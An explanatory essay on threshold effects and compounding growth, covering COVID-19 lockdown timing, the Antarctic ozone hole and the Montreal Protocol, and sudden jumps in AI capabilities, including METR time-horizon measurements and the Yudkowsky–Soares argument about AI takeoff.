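Deaths were also a very late signal, so the response lag began long before the government had decided anything. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) draws on studies in which symptoms typically began about five days after infection, and patients who died did so 18 to 20 days after their symptoms began, on average. If infections doubled every three days, someone who died 24 days after infection had caught the virus eight doublings earlier, when there were 1/256 as many new infections a day.

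Testing should have given an earlier signal, but Britain did too little of it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that by 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. If the true number was four times the estimate, the epidemic was two doublings, or six days, further along than they believed. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

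### Estimates of what a week cost

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its *Module 2 report* says the evidence suggests this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from modelling done in 2021 and matches the results of Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London.

Their model divides the population of each of England's seven health regions by age and moves simulated people from susceptible to infected and then to recovery, hospital or death. It treats care homes separately. The researchers fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and tests for infection and antibodies. To represent changes in behaviour, they let the transmission rate change linearly between the dates of major government measures. They then reran the model with the lockdown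 a week earlier and a week later.

The model estimates 48,600 first-wave deaths with lockdown on its actual date, 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400) with an earlier lockdown, and 132,800 with a later one. Both changes are less than fivefold. The epidemic was no longer growing freely in the week before lockdown, and the model allows transmission to start falling from 16 March, when the government issued its advice.

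When the lockdown ended mattered much less than when it started. Lifting it two weeks sooner would have added an estimated 9,400 deaths by December, about a ninth of the 84,200 that starting it a week later would have added. The smaller estimate is so uncertain that lifting the lockdown sooner might even have reduced deaths. When infections are doubling, a week of inaction leaves a much bigger epidemic to bring down, whereas by the end of a lockdown few infections remain to multiply.

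In a preprint, epidemiologists simulated the spread of COVID-19 across 3,142 US counties, including commuting and other travel between them. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how transmission had changed between 15 March and 3 May 2020, then simulated the same changes happening a week earlier. In that simulation, there were about 35,000 fewer deaths by 3 May (range 28,000 to 42,000), a reduction of 54 percent. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 58,000 deaths, or 89 percent. In the New York area, where the virus was spreading fast, acting one week earlier would have prevented 86 percent of deaths, a sevenfold reduction.

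The same team also simulated what would happen if R rose to 1.5 after restrictions ended. Confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks because of the delay between infection and a positive test, so officials watching the daily count would have seen a decline while infections were already rising.

We can infer little from these estimates about the pandemic as a whole. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry doesn't claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's eventual death toll of 227,000. Knock and colleagues warn that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner.

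### Had people already changed their behaviour?

The main criticism of the Imperial model is that it attributes earlier changes to the lockdown. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model and replaced its straight lines with a flexible curve, so that the estimate of when transmission fell depended more on the data. They also corrected the time from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In their version, R had probably dropped below one some days before the lockdown. They conclude that there is "no sound basis" for using the original model to estimate how many people would have died if the lockdown had started at a different time.

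Some of their objections are to what the original leaves out. It assumes that people can't pass on the virus before they have symptoms, which lengthens the modelled time between one infection and the next and raises the R needed to explain the observed growth. It also omits infections caught in hospital, which reportedly made up a quarter of hospital cases at times. Such shortcuts may do little harm when a model only describes what happened, but they do more when it has to predict an epidemic that never took place.

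Wood reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method, using the dates of deaths and the usual length of fatal illness to estimate when people were infected. Fatal infections in the UK were already falling before the lockdown took effect on 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later. The method assumes that infections change fairly smoothly, which could blur the date of a sudden drop, though Wood looked for this bias. Wood and Wit think the milder measures before the lockdowns may have done much more than the Imperial model implies, but they don't argue that lockdowns had no effect.

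Like Knock and colleagues, other British studies found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below one, but they cover the same epidemic and may share some of the same assumptions. A better approach is to estimate the effect of timing without trying to determine which measure worked. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* models voluntary distancing and the lockdown both starting a week earlier. It estimates that England would have had 74 percent fewer confirmed cases by 1 June, about 34,000 fewer deaths, and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. The US model also shifts everything together, so neither result depends on whether people stayed at home because of the law or because of the news.

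Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University, in their review *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, complained that lumping the measures together limits what anyone can conclude from the US model. Much of the voluntary change in March may have come from fear as people watched hospitals fill up in other countries, and a government can't make people frightened a week earlier by issuing an order a week earlier.

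Other critics distrust the modelling altogether. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 percent on average, and a study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. Data from real countries are a useful check on models. However, governments often act because an outbreak looks bad, which can make early action appear useless, and an average over many countries is weak evidence about one week in England. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The Inquiry does attribute the figure to modelling in its short summary, but it writes there that modelling "shows" there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths, which is more confident than the full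 report's "the evidence suggests".

Cutting contacts a week earlier, while infections were still growing quickly, would almost certainly have prevented many first-wave deaths. The figure of 23,000 is much less certain. The Imperial model gives a range of roughly 10,000 to 33,000, which assumes the model is right about what made transmission fall.

### Exponential growth bias

People also tend to underestimate compounding, even with the figures in front of them, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments that tested Americans for this bias in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

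In the first experiment, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they weren't simply playing down the disease. In the second experiment, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that people forget how the spread speeds up, which partly corrected their guesses.

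In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later, when five doublings would have multiplied it by 32. One group answered straight away. The other worked up to its answer in three-day steps, and its final estimates were 173 percent higher. In both the second and third experiments, the people who got help were also more supportive of social distancing, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the change in estimates. Differences that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 in the second experiment and one in 40 in the third.

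Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the work with German students that November. The students' bias was about as strong as in the earlier work, despite months of news about exponential spread. A simple explanation again reduced the bias and raised approval of contact restrictions.

Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth isn't enough to avoid doing it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 percent of the participants estimating case numbers expected other people to guess too low, yet they still guessed too low themselves. Participants did better when the experimenters gave them doubling times instead of daily growth rates. "Cases double every three days" and "cases grow by 26 percent a day" describe the same epidemic, but the first makes it much easier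 to see how many more cases a week's delay would cause.

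## The ozone hole: a threshold that models missed and a treaty that worked

Ozone is a three-atom form of oxygen. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s, about a third of the ozone over part of Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Scientists had warned for a decade that industrial chemicals would thin the layer, but they expected a small, slow loss at a different height. The threshold was a temperature, and the damage grew faster than its cause because of a chemical reaction that needs two molecules of the same kind to meet. Lost ozone doesn't cause further losses in the way that neutrons and infections cause more of their kind.

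### How chlorine destroys ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans and as solvents because these chemicals react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so air currents eventually carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine.

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). If the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would deplete ozone, and for the next decade most of the concern was about this cycle. It works best at an altitude of around 40 kilometres, where loose oxygen atoms are common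 but there is little ozone to lose. Lower down, most of the chlorine ends up in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't react with ozone.

The Antarctic winter frees that chlorine. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over the continent during the polar night. Thin clouds of nitric acid and water form in the stratosphere below about −78°C, and ice clouds form at still lower temperatures. The two stable compounds react on the cloud particles and give off chlorine gas. Sunlight returns at the end of winter and splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone and become chlorine monoxide.

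Loose oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so the chlorine gets free by another route:

- Two chlorine atoms each take an oxygen atom from ozone: 2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂
- The two chlorine monoxide molecules join: ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Sunlight breaks up the pair: Cl₂O₂ → 2Cl + O₂

Each cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules and frees both chlorine atoms to start again. The slowest step, in which two chlorine monoxide molecules join, sets the speed of the cycle. Because the two molecules must meet, the rate of this step rises with the square of chlorine monoxide's concentration, as the number of possible collisions among objects in a shared space rises with the square of their number.

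To illustrate with round numbers, suppose spring has 40 days with enough cold and sunlight, and one part per billion of chlorine monoxide destroys 0.25 percent of the original ozone each day at the altitude of the clouds. The daily loss stays the same until the ozone is nearly gone, because it depends on the amount of chlorine monoxide and hardly at all on how much ozone is left.

| Chlorine monoxide (parts per billion) | Ozone lost per day | Ozone lost in 40 days | Loss in 40 days if it were only proportional |
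|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.25% | 90% | 30% |

The third part per billion of chlorine does five times as much damage as the first. If chlorine takes decades to build up, people watching the first stage see perhaps a tenth of the ozone disappear, at one height, over one continent, for a few weeks a year, and they could easily attribute the loss to the weather.

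More chlorine always makes ozone loss a little worse, so there is no sharp threshold in the amount of chlorine, but there is one in temperature. A few degrees above the temperature at which stratospheric clouds form, most of the chlorine stays in inactive compounds, and the same amount destroys far less ozone. The Arctic stratosphere holds about as much chlorine as the Antarctic, but its winters are usually warmer, and it loses much less ozone.

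### What the British found

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. At its Halley Bay station, it used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. The results are in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

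According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the spring ozone layer over Halley had thinned by 1984 to about two thirds of its thickness in earlier decades, from roughly 300 Dobson units to 200. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the data, thought at first that this might be a local oddity of purely scientific interest. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the result in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* and suggested that chlorine was responsible.

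The fall was abrupt only compared with what people had expected. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, describes a smooth decline from about 1975, in spring only. The models of the time predicted nothing like it. NASA's Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters recall that scientists expected average global ozone to fall by about 1 percent per decade, too little to detect for ten years or more. Farman and colleagues pointed out that such forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which followed a single column of air at 30 degrees north, and that people often accepted the results as estimates for the whole planet. The models also left out reactions on cloud particles. Better figures for the reactions they included would not have revealed the hole, just as better data on lithium-6 would not have warned the designers of Castle Bravo about lithium-7.

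### The flagged satellite readings

In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the satellite data, reject the popular story that NASA's software threw away the low readings as errors and that NASA discovered the hole in its own data only after the British paper came out. They say this story has reached many textbooks.

The software did flag the readings. It calculated ozone amounts by comparing ultraviolet measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It couldn't reliably process values far outside that range, so it marked them as suspect. Processing was running about nine months late, and the readings for October 1983 weren't processed until June 1984. (Gavin Schmidt's reconstruction for RealClimate (2017) puts the start of that work in August.) According to Bhartia and McPeters, the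 team noticed the cluster of flagged readings within hours.

The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for measurements from the ground. The only suitable published ones came from the American station at the South Pole. These showed normal ozone levels, about twice the satellite values, but they were wrong, probably because of an operator's error, and their owners later retracted them. The Halley readings would have resolved the disagreement, but the British had not sent them to the international data centre. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings that agreed with the satellite. That December, five months before the British paper appeared, the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference.

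Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and RealClimate relies partly on their statements. The December 1984 submission is the best evidence for their account, because it can't have been a reaction to a paper published in May 1985.

They also describe an earlier missed chance in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to report values of around 200 units at Halley and ask whether satellites could confirm them. The letter went to someone who worked on ozone measurements from the ground, balloons and rockets, and there is no record that he passed it on to the satellite team in Maryland. Even if he had, it might not have caused much alarm, because satellites had occasionally measured values that low over Antarctica since 1970. The surprise was the downward trend, which nobody could see without a long record.

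The flag therefore caused little delay. The processing backlog added nine months, and the wrong readings from the South Pole added a few more. The longest delay was the decade or so between the start of the decline at Halley and its publication. But the satellite showed that the hole covered the whole continent, which the British could not have established from the ground. Rowland gave one of the first maps to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November 1985.

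### A treaty before the explanation

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole. Solomon and colleagues had proposed the reaction on cloud particles the year before. Other researchers suspected nitrogen compounds that solar activity had produced high in the atmosphere, and Bowman (1986) found signs in the satellite data that changes in air circulation had contributed to the decline. During the final negotiations, scientists were sending research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole. They found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell, strong evidence for the chlorine explanation, but the findings came out after the treaty was signed.

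It is unclear how much the hole influenced the negotiators. *NASA data aids ozone hole's journey to recovery*, a NASA article reposted by ENN, credits the discovery with adding urgency. Bhartia and McPeters point out that plans to phase out the chemicals predated the discovery, which they think arguably had no direct effect on the signing. But they have no doubt that it later helped the public and policymakers accept the cuts. The two accounts are compatible if the older theory led governments to start negotiating and the hole made it harder for them to withdraw.

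The treaty originally required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. CFCs stay in the air for many decades, so chlorine would have kept accumulating even after that cut. The treaty worked because its members could tighten it quickly. They had to review the limits at least every four years, using a new scientific assessment. If they failed to reach consensus, they could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule bound every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996.

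Other provisions encouraged countries to join. Members restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

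Because the limits were dates and percentages for production, the delegates never had to agree on how much chlorine the atmosphere could take.

### The world without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which nobody regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. In the model, chemistry, temperature and winds all affect one another. Simulated ozone falls 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065. The polar losses eventually last all year. By 2060, sunburn-causing ultraviolet light in the northern mid-latitudes in summer has more than doubled in strength.

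In the simulated world, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays about constant until 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058. As ozone disappears elsewhere, the circulation changes, and more air rises over the tropics and cools as it rises. Eventually the air is cold enough for the reactions on particles that cause the Antarctic hole. Someone who monitored only tropical ozone would have had more than seventy years of reassuring data before the collapse.

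This result comes from one model with a single, severe assumption about growth. The hole was visible from 1985 and would have worsened every decade, so governments would probably have acted before 2053 even without this treaty. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the chemistry than about how much damage people would have allowed.

Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland. In his Nobel lecture, he argued that if industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Atom for atom, bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone as chlorine by his estimate, because its compounds break up easily and it doesn't need cold clouds to free it. Crutzen concluded that humanity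 had been extremely lucky. Chemists had chosen CFCs because they were safe to use in kitchens and factories, without considering their effect on the stratosphere.

### Recovery

With current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official forecast in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. Those dates come from the 2022 assessment. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next assessment's executive summary as published and the full report as due at the end of 2026.

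The head of the Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere is responding much more slowly. The concentration of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000, about 15 years after the ozone hole was discovered, and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole. The official forecast is that Antarctic ozone will recover about eighty years after the discovery. Countries could not have shortened that wait much by acting faster in 1987, because most of it is the time CFCs already in the air take to break down, but acting earlier would have kept some of those CFCs out of the air.

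The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. At its peak, the 2026 hole covered 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90 percent of the record set in 2000. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals barely changed between the two seasons, but an unusually strong polar vortex in 2026 enlarged the area cold enough for ozone loss. The 2026 hole would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

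The treaty still allows factories to use some ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, and these chemicals leak more than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade. Catching such problems requires measuring the air as well as checking the figures countries report. Measurements and reported figures already don't match for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers. Yet at the November 2026 meeting, members failed to agree on terms for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

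### Why this was easier than most cases

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore regulate a few dozen factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The large producers also stood to sell the substitutes, which gave them a reason to accept limits that applied to their competitors too.

Not all the substitutes were ready in 1987, but spray cans could already use other propellants, and a firm deadline gave companies a reason to finish developing the rest. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were among the substitutes, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to amend the treaty to cut HFCs as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year,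 according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The harm was also easy to see and to fear. A satellite map showed a hole the size of a continent, and people understood that more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer. It also helped that the first place cold enough for a hole to form was Antarctica, where almost no one lives.

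## When small improvements in AI models bring large changes in what they can do

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. As developers add computing power and data, the average prediction error falls smoothly. But a model's ability to do a particular task sometimes appears to jump, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. If they are, a new model could have a dangerous ability that earlier models showed little sign of.

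### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the typical case as one in which models do no better than guessing up to a certain scale and then do much better. One of Wei's examples, cited in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is modular arithmetic, the kind of sum in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Accuracy was flat across the smaller models, with no sign of the coming improvement, and suddenly began to rise once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations.

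Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.1 percent. At 70 percent accuracy per digit it will score 3 percent, at 90 percent it will score 35 percent, and at 97 percent it will score 74 percent. As the model steadily improves, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When the researchers replotted results using measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

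*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step reasoning in Korean. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The paper also scored each step separately. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' scores on every intermediate step. It failed only on the last step, a simple division, probably because errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

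This makes a jump easier to predict but no less important. Someone who needs a ten-digit answer can't use one with a wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score is what matters to them. But accuracy per digit gives earlier warning of a jump, because it rises while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

Some jumps remain even when tests give partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice exams. They measured both whether each model chose the right answer and how much probability it gave that answer. Both measures rose sharply only once the model's prediction error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and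 vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training.

Chance also affects whether and where these jumps appear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that had the same data and settings but different random starting values. Performance rose gradually with size for some starting values and jumped for others. The probability of learning a skill may rise smoothly with size even though any one model either learns it or doesn't. A company that trains a single model of each size would then see a jump at a size determined partly by luck. This evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained larger ones, because training many large models from scratch costs too much.

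Researchers have predicted some jumps in small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), they trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting values and watched for a component that attends to the previous word. Its appearance predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically about 15 percent of a training run in advance. The rule also worked on two new set-ups without false alarms, but it failed on an artificial language in which attending to the previous word was useful in itself. There it raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the models could not learn the later skill. A stricter rule based on more of the mechanism fixed this. This method is the closest AI equivalent of the inverse-count plot that Fermi's team used, but it works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

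A model's abilities can also jump after training, when users change how they prompt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that became sharply better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed this improvement. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

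### Why long tasks magnify small errors

Many useful jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps in a row succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps that a model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
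|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When p is close to one, the formula is roughly n = 0.69/(1 − p). This has the same hyperbolic form as the formula for a chain reaction just below its threshold, with p in place of k. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point to the model's score on a test of single steps, but makes the tasks it can complete ten times longer.

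In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. For task length to double at regular intervals, accuracy has to rise from 98 percent to 99, then 99.5, then 99.75. Each gain is half the one before, so a chart of accuracy flattens while the length of tasks a model can complete grows exponentially.

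One experiment gave models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model's accuracy on the whole task fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

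Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

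The same researchers measured how many steps a model could complete in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent per step. That difference would show up on few ordinary exams, but it allowed GPT-5 to complete tasks about five times as long.

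Outside such experiments, errors are rarely independent. A model that repeats its mistakes will do worse than the formula predicts, and one that tests its work and fixes mistakes will do better. Some steps are also much harder than others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found evidence of this when it ran a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If failures were random slips at a constant rate, fewer than one task in ten would have had the same result every time. The agent's failures therefore depended heavily on the task, and a single new skill could turn a whole group of failures into successes.

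### Measured time horizons

METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

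From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

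Forecasters have had trouble predicting this curve even though it is fairly smooth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly scale up a training method called reinforcement learning. The November figures show no slowdown yet. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though this was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January guess already felt much too conservative. The 24-hour guess now looks quite good, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

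The speed of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Human times are particularly unreliable for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

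Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 3 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model produced a large change in its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

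The bigger problem is that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unclear goals. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the project. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that when recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed automatic tests, maintainers of the software projects would still reject about half of them.

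METR's November update includes tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the new AI tests designed by models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving here too, but METR expects the trend to remain hard to measure.

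In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from a different index of AI ability, not from METR's own tests of those models, and some of the tasks employees give AI may be impossible for anyone. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of ordinary office work.

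### Finishing a job without help

Exponential growth in the horizon can still produce a fairly sudden change in who does a job. Suppose a project requires 40 hours of human work and the chance of failure is the same in every hour. A model with a five-hour horizon, about that of the best model METR had measured at the start of 2026, would finish the project 0.4 percent of the time. As the horizon doubles to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours, the chance of success rises to 6, 25, 50, 71 and 84 percent. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, the model would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding in 18 months.

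The effect on work can be more abrupt than one would expect from these percentages. As long as a person has to follow every step in case something goes wrong, AI may save only part of that person's time. Once they can hand over whole projects and check only the results, they can run many projects at once. If the work is AI research, this could also speed up later AI progress.

How reliable a model must be before it is useful depends on how much harm its failures do and how easy they are to spot. If the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of about nine hours at 80 percent and only 23 minutes at 99 percent. A programmer who can run a test and try again may accept 50 percent, but a hospital would not, so the same model may become useful in one profession years before another. METR doesn't publish a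 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much larger jumps than these. Their argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and can be set out in five steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but they have no extra module for engineering.
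2. The brains of our ancestors changed gradually, becoming slightly bigger and slightly better over many generations.
3. These small changes led to an enormous gap in ability, and did so quickly by evolutionary standards. Humans can travel to the moon and chimpanzees can't.
4. Intelligence therefore has at least one threshold, where a little more of the same ingredients makes a very large difference.
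5. If this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

They add that nobody knows which change in the human brain mattered, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar point. Reaching that point might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and another decade of research.

One objection is that culture explains most of the gap. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but never built a rocket. Later generations could build one because they had accumulated knowledge and passed it on. A defender of the argument can reply that accumulating culture is itself a threshold effect. If each generation forgets as much as it discovers, knowledge stays at a low level, but a slightly better memory or language could let it grow for thousands of years. This reply supports the fourth step but somewhat weakens the fifth, because language models train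 on human writing and so begin with much of that culture. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

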